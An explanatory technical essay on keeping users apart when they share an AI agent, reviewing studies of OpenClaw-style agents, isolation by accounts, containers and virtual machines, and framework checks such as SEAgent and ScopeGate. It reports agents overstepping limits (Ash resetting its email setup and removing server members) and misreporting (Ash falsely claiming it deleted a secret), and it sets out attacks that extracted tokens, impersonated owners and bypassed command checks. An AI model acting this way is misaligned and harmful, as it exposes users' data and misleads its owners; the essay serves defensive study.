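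The researchers conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. This fits the results on IronClaw, where seven attacks worked with each of the other models and six with GPT-5.5. The model mattered much more on OpenClaw: all 16 attacks worked with Qwen, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 5 with GPT-5.5. To save money, the researchers didn't adapt their prompts for OpenClaw, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. But refusals clearly stopped some direct requests, and they would probably stop some colleagues who ask for something out of curiosity.

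Newer models may refuse more often. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, OpenClaw added support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, well after the experiment. But the GPT-5.5 results give little reason to expect the same behaviour in every framework.

### Few trials, default settings and an unsupported use

Three trials can show that an attack is possible but are too few to measure reliably how often it works. The study records an attack as successful if it works at least once in three trials, so an attack that works 30% of the time would be recorded as failed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A "no" for Nanobot may therefore mean that the attack needed more attempts.

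OpenClaw's default settings probably made some attacks easier. Direct messages from different users shared one session, so a user may have needed only to ask about an earlier part of the conversation to get someone else's data. Separate sessions would prevent this, but a shell command could still read another session's transcript.

Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that a security-conscious user might choose stricter settings, but they reply that this takes expert knowledge an average user can't be expected to have, and that a system should be secure by default. That is a convincing answer about settings, but OpenClaw's developers could still object that an attack from one paired user on another isn't a vulnerability in OpenClaw. In May 2026, their security documentation was written for a personal assistant with a single trusted operator and ruled out sharing an agent with adversarial users,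 so no setting within a single gateway was supposed to withstand such an attack.

The objection has since weakened. According to its documentation, by July OpenClaw supported group chats and use by several people, as long as they belonged to a team whose members trust each other. Ana and Ben are in such a team, so the experiment is relevant to a use the project now supports.

Pirch and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the developers of all four agents. In one respect, OpenClaw's defaults have become more permissive since then. In its September notes for version 2026.9.2, OpenClaw warns operators that an agent with session tools can now, by default, read and search the conversations of other agents on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. Giving Ana and Ben separate agents on one gateway would therefore not separate their conversations by default. OpenClaw's developers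 regard this as consistent with one circle of trust per gateway, and the documentation explains how to narrow the access.

IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw were each only a few months old at the time of the experiment, so its results come from early versions and may not apply to later ones.

### Agents that hold their users' credentials

The risk increases when the agent holds personal credentials instead of one shared token. In July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team described six months of tests on agents, most of which people used through chat. The team reported that the most common failure was a failure to restrict who could use the agent. It found several agents that held credentials for individual users and answered any authorized user on the internal network.

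Suppose Ana has connected her calendar and email account to such an agent. If Ben asks it to send an email, the email can go out under Ana's name, and the email provider has no reason to suspect that someone else requested it. The red team was often able to collect such credentials and use them outside the agent. If Ben did this, removing him from the chat would not be enough, because he could keep using Ana's token until it expired or someone revoked it.

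The testers found tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables. Some were refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Restrictions on outgoing network connections made the testers' work slower and less reliable but didn't fully protect the secrets. The testers could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat by working up to the request in small steps. Posing as an administrator or someone debugging the system was also very effective.

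Agents that ignored unauthorized users were significantly harder to attack, but ignoring those users doesn't separate Ana from Ben, because both are authorized. NVIDIA also recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of the person who invokes it, which would separate them.

The company doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often the attacks worked, and it promotes its own sandbox as one of the remedies. Its account is useful evidence that these weaknesses occur in real deployments, but it doesn't show how common they are.

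Okta, which sells identity management products, reported similar behaviour in agents built on OpenClaw. According to the security news site SC Media, Okta's researchers simulated the takeover of a Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused to give them a token in the chat, but they manipulated it into posting a screenshot that showed the token. Another agent disclosed a refresh token and only then warned that the token should be revoked.

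### Agents that obey people other than their owner

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when people other than the owner talk to an agent for days. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, Discord access and, in most cases, an email account. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Two agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

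The agents had unrestricted shell access, and some could act as administrators. The researchers wanted to find out which failures can occur, not how often, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so their cases don't give a failure rate.

The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of the tasks that non-owners gave them, as long as the request didn't look harmful. They listed files, disclosed their contents and transferred data, even when this didn't help the owner. Another agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for more, it supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

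Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a social security number, bank details and medical information. It refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a non-owner asked for the emails themselves, it returned them with the number and bank details included. The model treated the number as sensitive when a request mentioned it, but not when a requested email contained it. A filter that checks only for suspicious requests would have the same weakness.

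Non-owners could also change how an agent worked for others. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an online document that the researcher could still edit. He later added instructions and a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent unprompted. This resembles Ben's price list, except that the link in memory let the researcher influence later conversations.

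Some harm didn't involve disclosure. A non-owner asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its local email setup and did so after she agreed. The owner's agent lost access to its email, but the message remained in the provider's mailbox. Because Ash wrongly reported that it had deleted the secret, the case also supports the decision by Pirch and colleagues to monitor the system itself.

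The agents did refuse some requests. Jarvis, which had disclosed the emails, would not alter them directly in storage, even after a non-owner pointed out that it had the technical means. One agent also rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that falsely claimed system authority. But when the same person asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used the same model.

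Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, who else is affected and what it owes each of them. Without one, they write, agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". Training may contribute to this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that most models learn from conversations with a single user and don't learn to track who may see which information. It cites work by Mireshghallah and colleagues, in which agents that summarised meetings with several participants leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases despite explicit privacy instructions. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, also finds that assistants can lose track of differences in authority between the people who instruct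 them.

A model can also be wrong about who is speaking. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner changed his Discord display name to that of the owner of the agent Ash. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that his user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was not the owner's. The non-owner then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted its memory and instruction files at his request, and gave him administrative access.

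The researchers suggest putting the owner's fixed user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the model can compare it with the sender's ID in every channel. This would make impersonating the owner harder, but it would still rely on the model to make the comparison. An agent may also do what a non-owner asks when nobody is pretending to be the owner, as Mira did by complying with the request that Doug refused.

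## Separating users with processes, containers and virtual machines

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the model's refusals can give Ana and Ben separate agents and use the operating system to keep the two apart. Stronger methods of separation generally require more resources. Anthropic documents options for its coding agent, Claude Code, ranging from a light sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine.

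### A separate account for each person

The simplest boundary is the same file permission check that did not protect Ana's folder in the earlier example. Suppose the operator creates two accounts, `agent-ana` and `agent-ben`, and runs a complete agent under each. Ana's folder now belongs to `agent-ana` and keeps mode 700. If Ben asks his agent for her invoices, the process runs with the user ID of `agent-ben`, so the kernel applies the permissions for other users, which mode 700 sets to none, and denies access. Ana's own requests still work because her agent's account owns the folder.

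The operator also has to separate the rest of the agent's data by user. If the session records or API keys stay in a directory that both accounts can open, Ben can still read them.

Both accounts still share the kernel, the directory tree, the network, the processor and the main memory. On many Linux systems, each can also see which programs the other is running and with what arguments. OpenClaw's *Fleet*, which documents a tool for running many separate OpenClaw instances, warns that a token passed as an argument may appear in process listings. The most likely failure is an ordinary mistake, such as giving Ana's folder mode 755 instead of 700, which would let anyone on the server read the files in it whose own modes allow it. A flaw in the kernel, or in a program that runs as root on behalf of ordinary users, could also break the boundary.

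Linux can restrict a process more tightly than its account does. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines two kernel features to do this. Landlock limits the files and network ports a process may use. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or do anything else outside its own memory. Neither feature needs administrator rights. An operator could therefore keep the single account `agent` and still start each of Ben's commands with access to Ben's folder only.

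Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel, the tool's supervising process and the agent framework are trustworthy, so their design does not cover flaws in these components. Software outside the model also has to choose the right folder for each message.

### Namespaces, resource limits and containers

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system. In a separate mount namespace, Ben's processes see a directory tree that the operator has assembled for them, and the operator can leave out Ana's folder. The path `/srv/agent/ana` then doesn't exist for Ben's processes, so a mistake in the folder's permissions can't expose it to them. Other namespaces give the group its own process numbers and network connections.

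Namespaces don't stop Ben's runaway script from using all the server's memory and bringing down Ana's agent. Linux control groups, or cgroups, can prevent this by limiting the memory, processor time and number of processes a group may use. Wang and Zheng avoid cgroups and instead have their supervisor count what a program requests. They think this is enough for buggy code, but that cgroups are stronger against someone deliberately trying to exhaust the kernel's memory.

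A container combines namespaces and cgroups with a file system built from an image, which is a packaged copy of the programs the container needs. Images can take up a lot of disk space. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that the images for one set of software-engineering tasks took up 295 GB, while its own method of preparing environments, which uses no images, took up 13.5 GB. Ana's and Ben's agents could run from the same image, so storage matters less for them than for a service where every task needs different software.

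Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Careless configuration can also break the boundary between containers, even without a bug. For example, if the operator mounts Docker's control socket into Ben's container, a program there can use it to start another container with Ana's folder in it.

Programs that share a kernel can also slow each other down. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), one program ran for 80 minutes while up to seven others, added one every ten minutes, made heavy demands on memory. Performance fell for programs running directly on the host, in ordinary containers and under gVisor, a stronger kind of container, because they were competing for the same locks in the host kernel. These locks let only one process at a time change certain shared records. Programs in small virtual machines were slower just after starting, but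 the other programs did not affect them over time. On a shared kernel, Ben can therefore delay Ana's work, though he can't read her invoices this way.

### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself as far as it can. If Ben's commands try to exploit a flaw in the host kernel, they first have to get past Sentry. But Sentry still depends on the host's operating system, so *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of full virtualization. Sentry also lacks some system calls, and programs that need them won't run.

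*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents running under gVisor in healthcare. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. Users would hardly have noticed, because each call to the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. An agent that compiles large programs all day would probably slow down more.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so if Ben exploits a flaw to take control of his machine's kernel, he doesn't automatically control the host or Ana's machine. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine. Firecracker, a program for running very small virtual machines, emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. Ben's and Ana's machines still share the hardware, the virtualization software, the host's administrator and any folder or network the operator connects to both.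 A flaw in the virtualization software or the processor could break the separation.

### Start-up time and memory

Published start-up times differ widely, partly because researchers stop timing at different points. The approximate figures below come from Wang and Zheng. The times to a running container come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which promotes a competing system.

| Boundary | Approximate start-up time | Time to a running container |
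|---|---|---|
| Process restricted with Sandlock | 6 ms | – |
| Process in namespaces (bubblewrap, firejail) | 30 ms | – |
| Docker container | 300 ms | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | – | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine | 100 ms | 2.4 s |

Firecracker starts faster than Docker in one column but takes four times as long in the other. *Goldilocks Isolation* attributes its high figure to timing everything up to the start of the container, whereas Firecracker's developers had reported only the virtual machine's boot time. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), a small program inside a Firecracker machine was ready after about 94 milliseconds, or about 30 when the machine had been configured in advance. Preparing the software inside a sandbox can therefore take longer than creating the sandbox itself. *Readie* (2026) shortens this preparation by restoring sandboxes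 from snapshots, so that they are ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

Start-up time matters more when the operator creates new isolation boundaries often. If the agent runs 30 short commands in a minute and each gets a new Docker container that takes 300 milliseconds to start, start-up takes 9 seconds in total. With Sandlock, the 30 start-ups take about 0.2 seconds in total. If Ana keeps one container for the whole morning, she waits for start-up only once.

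A container or virtual machine takes up memory for as long as it stays open. *TideSand* (2026) recorded agents that used the processor in short bursts but kept their memory between them. Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel. In *Nanvix* (2026), an application used about ten times as much memory in a small Linux virtual machine as in the paper's own stripped-down design. For an operator with many users, memory is therefore likely to be a tighter limit than start-up time.

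### One container around the agent, or one around each person

Suppose the operator puts the existing shared agent into a Docker container and mounts `/srv/agent` inside it as `/data`. Ben asks for the total of Ana's invoices, and the model calls the shell tool with `cat /data/ana/invoices/*`. The command succeeds because it runs in the same container and under the same account as the agent's work for Ana. The container keeps the agent away from the web server's files and the rest of the host, which limits the damage if the agent runs something destructive, but it doesn't protect Ana's files from Ben. This is why, in tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw's container stopped most attacks on the host but not the theft of another user's data.

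Now suppose the operator runs two complete agents, each in its own container. Ana's container has only her folder, mounted as `/data`, and Ben's has only his. A small program outside the containers checks each sender's user ID and passes the message to the right one. If Ben sends the same request, the model may be just as likely to comply, but its command will fail because Ana's folder isn't in Ben's container. Other paths and commands will fail for the same reason.

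| What Ben wants to reach | One container around the shared agent | An agent and a container for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's invoices | within reach | out of reach |
| Ana's conversations and the agent's memory of them | within reach | out of reach |
| API keys stored for Ana | within reach | out of reach |
| The web server's files on the host | out of reach | out of reach |
| A customer database that both agents open with one shared token | within reach | within reach |

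An intermediate arrangement is to have a single agent run its tools in separate containers. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes this option, which is off by default. If the operator turns it on for every session and changes nothing else, OpenClaw creates one container per agent, so Ana's and Ben's commands still run in the same container. The operator can choose one container per session instead, but direct messages share a session by default, so Ana and Ben would still share a container until the operator also separated their sessions. Another setting sandboxes every session except the main one. By default, Ana's and Ben's direct messages share that main session, so their commands would keep running on the host.

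Even with every setting right, the sandbox separates sessions rather than people, so everyone in a group chat uses the same container. The gateway stays on the host and handles everyone's conversations. By default, a sandboxed session can look up only itself and its descendant sessions, but according to OpenClaw, an unsandboxed agent on the same gateway can still read the sandboxed session's transcript. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" and presents it mainly as a way to limit the damage when the model does something foolish.

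### OpenClaw's rule of one gateway for each circle of trust

OpenClaw treats each gateway as a single trust boundary, whether it serves one operator or a team. Its developers therefore normally close a vulnerability report without action if it is about users bypassing the session key, which only routes messages and is not a form of authorization. They do the same with a report that depends on hostile users sharing one host.

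OpenClaw has nevertheless added controls for teams. Its *Team setup* guide explains how an administrator can give people named roles, which determine whether they may see or continue other people's sessions, which agents they may use and whether their new sessions must run in a sandbox. By default, a guest who must use a sandbox gets a private workspace with no network connection. In the guide's sample configuration, guests can also read every shared session, including tool output, so the guide tells teams to keep sensitive work in draft sessions. An administrator can also hide other people's sessions from a role entirely.

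These roles could stop Ben from opening Ana's conversation in OpenClaw's control panel, but the developers don't offer them as isolation between tenants. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes the underlying permissions as a guardrail inside one trusted domain, and OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* says that roles organize people who already trust each other. All the checks happen in one gateway, so a mistake there can affect everyone who uses it. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026), a security advisory from April, describes a bug that gave some plugins permission to write when the original request had permission only to read. The advisory rates the severity as low and notes that it doesn't assume a multi-tenant service. The same bug could be more serious in a service that relied on that check to keep customers apart.

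OpenClaw prescribes a separate instance, called a cell, for each tenant. Each cell has its own container, stored state, credentials, workspace and chat accounts. The Fleet tool creates cells and by default limits each to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes. It also removes the special privileges Linux can grant to a process, prevents programs from gaining new ones, and gives each cell a separate internal network.

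By default, Fleet still lets a cell contact any address on the internet. Its optional disk limit doesn't cover the directories that hold a tenant's state, so one tenant could fill the host's disk unless the operator sets a quota on those directories. Fleet is also experimental, and its container settings may change without notice.

For riskier cases, OpenClaw suggests stronger boundaries around the cells, such as gVisor, Kata Containers or small virtual machines, and separate machines for hostile tenants. None of these separates people who share a cell. If Ana and Ben share one, Ben can still ask its agent for Ana's invoices.

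### The United Nations University's deployment

*Multi-User OpenClaw*, from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that UNU's internal service gives each user separate compute, storage and secrets. The containers run without administrator rights on a read-only system, can write only to the user's own workspace and can contact only approved services. UNU did not change OpenClaw's code. UNU's platform generates a configuration file for each user and restores the original if anyone alters it.

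To keep costs down, the platform shuts a workspace down after 30 minutes without activity and restarts it when the user returns or three minutes before a scheduled job. UNU reports 300 to 400 registered users, most of them idle at any moment, on five to seven servers that cost less than $450 a month in total, or at most $1.50 a month per registered user. UNU runs the default models on its own computers, so an organisation that uses a commercial model would also have to pay for that, and it would probably cost more than the servers.

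UNU checks the isolation with 93 automated tests. These can catch a change that reopens a known gap, but not a weakness nobody thought to test for. UNU doesn't report an outside review. It limits its claims to staff on trusted infrastructure and recommends stronger isolation for strangers on the public internet.

The shared-agent problem returns in one of UNU's own examples, where a user asks their agent about a data pipeline on Telegram and a colleague then mentions the same agent in Slack to ask about yesterday's report. The conversations are separate, but both people use the same workspace and files. If Ana connected her agent to a channel where Ben also writes, Ben would be giving instructions to an agent inside her container, even though the container was working as designed.

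### The argument for operating-system boundaries

The case for separating users this way rests on three premises:

1. Somebody can mislead the model into making a tool call it should not make.
2. A shell command can use all the authority of the account it runs under.
3. A command can get around a check that runs under the same account.

If all three hold and one account can open both users' files, Ben can eventually get the agent to run a command that reads Ana's. The boundary between users therefore has to be somewhere the agent's account can't control.

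The attacks by Pirch and colleagues worked on several models, which is strong evidence that somebody can mislead the model. A better model would refuse more often, but Ben would still get the invoices if it gave way on the hundredth attempt.

The premise about the shell holds because Linux gives a command the authority of its account unless something restricts it further. Landlock or a container can restrict it, but an operator who uses either has already added an operating-system boundary, as the argument recommends.

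A command can get around a check that examines only its text. Suppose the framework rejects any command that contains `/srv/agent/ana`. Ben can have the agent change to `/srv/agent` and run `cat a*/invoices/*`, or write a short script that assembles the path from pieces. Wang and Zheng similarly warn that blocking programs by name can fail because hostile code can rename or reimplement them. OpenClaw acknowledges that its command approval system doesn't cover every way an interpreter can load code, and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts where a strong boundary is necessary.

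Ben might also change the check itself. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents controlled file access with the same privileges they used to process input. If the rules are in a configuration file that the agent's account can write to, a shell command can edit them. An operator can prevent this by making another account the file's owner, so that the operating system enforces this boundary too.

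This conclusion applies to agents that can run commands or code, through a shell or an equivalent such as a tool that runs Python. The argument is much weaker for other agents. If an agent's only file tool looks up names in the requester's own folder, a misled model has no other way to reach Ana's files, and a correct check inside the framework can keep the users apart.

Operating-system boundaries also depend on correctly identifying who sent a message before the agent starts. The kernel can keep Ben's container away from Ana's, but it can't determine who wrote a message. If the program that distributes messages identifies senders by display name, Ben can call himself Ana and reach her agent. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent accepted an impostor based on the display name. Fleet has no shared distributor, because each cell has its own chat accounts. As a result, a company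 can't use Fleet's cells behind a single Slack bot for all its staff.

A boundary around Ana's agent also doesn't protect her from the malicious invoice from her supplier. For tasks that involve such untrusted text, Wang and Zheng propose separate stages, so that no stage both reads the text and has a network connection. They add that a single sandbox can't solve this problem, because a legitimate step often needs private data, outside text and a way to communicate.

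### Costs, shared folders, shared tokens and kernel flaws

The most obvious objection to running an agent for each person is that it takes more computing resources and maintenance. Start-up times are short compared with the wait for the model, and UNU's account suggests that idle workspaces need not use many resources. Memory is harder to save when everyone works at once. Twenty cells at Fleet's default limit could use up to 40 GB, though actual use may be lower. Somebody also has to update, monitor and back up twenty agents instead of one. For a team of three, that may be more work than the risk justifies, and separate accounts with a restricted shell would be a reasonable compromise.

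Shared folders weaken any of these boundaries, including a virtual machine. If the operator mounts all of `/srv/agent` into both containers, Ben can read Ana's invoices again. OpenClaw warns that folders mounted from the host bypass the sandbox's file system, and by default it refuses to mount several sensitive ones, such as those that hold login keys. Mounting only a common project folder is much safer, but anything Ben writes there can reach Ana's agent. If Ana's container gets the folder read-only, her agent can't damage Ben's files, but it can still read and follow an instruction he put in his price list.

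Shared credentials move the confused-deputy problem from the server to an online service. If Ana's and Ben's containers hold the same database token, their requests arrive under one account and the database can't distinguish them. *Tracekit Box* keeps credentials outside the virtual machine, where the agent can use them but not read them. This protects the token, but Ben's agent can still request Ana's records if the token gives access to everyone's. The operator needs separate credentials for each user, or a check at the service based on which user made the request.

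Kernel flaws are a serious objection to using containers to separate strangers. Linux is large and people keep finding bugs in it, so a hosting company can't assume that none of its customers will ever have a working exploit. gVisor and virtual machines reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. For Ana and Ben, the relevant comparison is with the shared agent, where Ben can get the invoices by typing one sentence in a chat. If they each have a container, he needs an unpatched flaw and either the skill to exploit it or an agent that can, and few colleagues would go that far by accident or out of curiosity.

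A host administrator can bypass every isolation boundary on that host. OpenClaw states that such an administrator can read a cell's data and environment variables, replace its image or enter its container. Tenants who don't want to trust the same administrator need separately administered virtual machines or physical hosts.

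## Separating users inside the agent framework

An operator can also have Ana and Ben share one agent, under the single account `agent`, and have the framework keep them apart. The operator then doesn't need to run an agent for each person, and the framework has information about each request that the kernel never receives.

### What the framework knows about a request

When Ana sends a message, the framework has her user ID on the chat service, the message text, its conversation and the list of tools the framework is about to offer the model. At the kernel level, there is only a process running as `agent` that reads a database file and sends encrypted data to the company that runs the model. If that file holds both users' transcripts, file permissions can only allow or deny access to the whole file, but the framework can load just the sender's rows.

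The framework also controls what goes into the context window, the text a model can use in one call. If ordinary code leaves Ana's conversation out of Ben's prompt, the model can't repeat it to him, however he words his request, unless a tool fetches it. The same is true of long-term memory. Pirch and colleagues suggest that a framework could keep a separate session cache and tool workspace for each user. Siu and colleagues point out that agent tests typically clear the context between tasks, so leaks from one user's session into another's don't show up.

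The framework can also take an action's meaning into account. If the model calls a tool to email a file to Ben, the framework can check the recipient and the attachment before anything leaves the server. The kernel handles the same action only as an encrypted connection to a mail server.

The framework can identify who sent a message fairly reliably, but it can identify why the model made a call much less reliably. The same call to delete a file may be a cleanup that Ana ordered or the result of an instruction on a web page. Distinguishing the two requires identifying which text led the model to make the call. Siu and colleagues define a function that returns this text, but only as an ideal that real systems approximate.

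### SEAgent's separate state for each user

In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues presented SEAgent, a framework that includes isolation between users, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They had first attacked existing defences in a smart home with an owner and guests. Guests could leave messages but had no right to open the front door. In one test, the researchers combined two instructions in a single prompt: the owner's request to read the guests' messages, and a guest's order to ignore that request and open the door. The model had been trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting prompt injection, but the attack still worked often enough to be practical, although the researchers give no rate. They conclude that a framework must keep different users' contexts apart.

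SEAgent checks tool calls before they run. While the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another, and compares it with a set of policies. For example, one policy blocks a sensitive tool that writes or executes something if the agent has already read unchecked text from an outside source. The policies rely on labels that somebody has given each tool in advance, which describe properties such as how sensitive the tool is and whether its output is trustworthy.

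For each user *u*, SEAgent keeps a separate state, which Ji and colleagues write as *S*ᵤ = (*C*ᵤ, *T*ᵤ, *R*ᵤ, *G*ᵤ, *M*ᵤ):

- *C*ᵤ is the context, with prompts and responses from that user's sessions only.
- *T*ᵤ is the set of invocation actions, meaning the tool calls and the messages to other agents.
- *R*ᵤ is the set of tool responses.
- *G*ᵤ is the graph of information flows, called the System View.
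- *M*ᵤ is the memory, called SEMemory. It stores the user's past requests and the tools' outputs, and a language model picks the entries that matter for the next request.

Ji and colleagues claim that this guarantees non-interference, meaning that nothing one user does can affect the state in which the agent works for another. They argue that a user's tool calls and tool responses follow from that user's own context and memory, and that the graph follows from those calls and that memory. If both statements are true, Ben cannot influence Ana's state.

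The problem is that a tool's response can depend on more than the input it receives. Unlike a calculator, a tool that reads a file returns a result that also depends on the file's contents. Suppose Ana asks about Ben's price list on Monday and again on Tuesday, and Ben changes a price in between. His change would alter the tool's response even if Ana's context and memory were identical both times. The claim therefore needs a further condition, that no tool's result for one user depends on data that another user can change.

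### A shell under SEAgent

A shell that runs under the account `agent` breaks this condition in both directions. Suppose Ben asks for Ana's invoices and the model calls the shell tool. SEAgent records the call in Ben's set of actions, the output in his set of responses and the text of the invoices in his context. All five components remain separate, but Ben still gets the invoices. None of the components is a folder, a process or an operating-system account, so the non-interference claim doesn't cover the shell.

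Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted SDK (a supplier's kit of ready-made software) and that an attacker can't directly interfere with the running system. These assumptions don't close the gap, because a shell from an honest supplier still runs whatever command it receives. If the framework stores Ana's memory in files that `agent` can write to, one such command could also change them, violating the second assumption.

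SEAgent's policies wouldn't necessarily stop Ben either. In the paper's policy language, a path can name agents, tools and databases but not users, so a policy can't treat Ana and Ben differently. Ben's direct request also involves no outside text, so it matches none of the policies in the paper, and SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches. Users can also choose to "always allow" a pattern that SEAgent has flagged, which adds a permanent exception to the policy database. The paper doesn't list that database among the components SEAgent keeps per user, so Ben's exception may apply to Ana as well unless the operator adds a separate copy for each person.

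Ji and colleagues left attacks by malicious users out of their experiments on the grounds that the isolation already dealt with them. They mostly tested injected content. On the AgentDojo benchmark, such attacks succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. These results are good evidence for the policies, provided the labels are right, but little evidence about how well SEAgent separates two people who share one agent.

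### Offering a tool and allowing a call

SEAgent checks each call as it happens. Many frameworks mainly restrict in advance which tools the model may use, which Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls capability gating. Here "capability" means an ability, not an unforgeable reference as in Hardy's usage. Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether this user may make this call with these arguments.

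Suppose the agent has a refund tool. Capability gating determines whether the tool is available to the model. Once it is, the model can propose a refund of €20 to a customer or €20,000 to a stranger, and both calls would satisfy the tool's schema.

Claude Code has both kinds of control. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A rule that denies only a pattern, such as shell commands that begin with `rm`, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Claude Code itself enforces both kinds of rule, regardless of what the model has read.

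### An audit of three frameworks

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic searched the public source code of three widely known projects for per-call authorization. LangChain (examined together with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He pinned the exact versions and examined whether each project, by default, checks the values in a call after the model proposes it and refuses the call if the check fails.

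All three controlled which tools the model could use, and none had such a check by default.

- In LangChain and LangGraph, the framework looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the input and runs it. A developer can add a step in which a person approves calls, but the default path has none. Callbacks, which let a developer's code observe events, can't reliably veto a call.
- LlamaIndex checks that a tool with the given name exists, then passes it the model's arguments. If the name is wrong, the model gets a "not found" message and can try again. Nobody receives a security alert.
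- The Stripe toolkit lets the developer choose the permitted actions, and a restricted Stripe key can narrow them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and the other details as the model supplied them.

Mellafe Zuvic also ran the LangChain case. He defined a tool that changes the account that receives a merchant's money, connected it to a simulated payment system and gave the framework a fixed call containing an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. The test shows how the framework handles a bad call, but it doesn't measure how often a model would make one, because he wrote the model's output himself.

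He doesn't present this as a vulnerability in any of the three. Their developers leave authorization to whoever builds the application, which is reasonable for a general library because they can't know each company's rules. The danger is that someone building a shared agent will assume the framework handles authorization. The audit doesn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

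How much this separation matters depends on how often models propose unauthorized calls. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic hid instructions that looked like a necessary part of the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60% of trials, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. He infers from prices that companies often choose cheaper models for agents that handle many requests, but he doesn't know which models any particular company uses.

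### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program between the model and the tools. It contains no language model. For each proposed call, it goes through these stages and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. Scope: is the tool in the operator's policy? A tool that the operator didn't list can't run.
2. Authorization: is each restricted argument on its list of allowed values? A payout to an account that isn't on the list fails here.
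3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, is the amount a real number between zero and the limit?
4. Idempotency: if the policy requires it, does the request carry a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice?
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every other stage. An error in the check also counts as a refusal.

An earlier version of ScopeGate's money stage refused amounts above the limit, but an attacker could get past it with NaN, a special value that means "not a number". Testing whether NaN is greater than the limit always returns false, so the stage did not refuse it. ScopeGate now accepts an amount only if a check confirms that it is in range.

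The policy must come from the operator and never from the model, even indirectly. If the agent could take the list of allowed accounts from an email or add to it during a conversation, an attacker who could mislead the agent about the payment could also mislead it about the list.

The first test used 48 calls designed to get around the check through misspelled tool names, invisible characters, look-alike letters and odd values for amounts. ScopeGate let none through. In the second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason after each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the 2 legitimate ones. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate control.

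These numbers are small. Even if one attempt in ten could get through, 29 refusals in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The simplicity of the check is a better reason for confidence, since a program that compares an account with a fixed list gives the same answer every time. Mellafe Zuvic, the paper's only author, designed both the defence and most of the attacks. All payments were simulated, and no outside group has repeated the tests. He says the tests don't prove that a bypass is impossible.

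A more practical limitation for Ana and Ben is that the published decision procedure never compares the call with the identity of the person who asked. It takes the call, the policy and some trusted context, but uses only the idempotency key from that context. If one policy lists both Ana's and Ben's accounts as valid destinations, Ben can have the agent pay Ana's refund into his own account. To prevent this, the operator would need a separate policy for each user, and the framework would have to use the verified sender ID to select the right one.

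### A file-path check for Ben

The same idea can protect files. For example, a framework with a `read_file` tool can check before each call that the path is in the sender's folder. When Ben is the sender, the framework allows only paths in `/srv/agent/ben`.

| What the model calls at Ben's request | Result |
|---|---|
| `read_file` on `/srv/agent/ben/prices.txt` | allowed |
| `read_file` on `/srv/agent/ana/march.txt` | refused |
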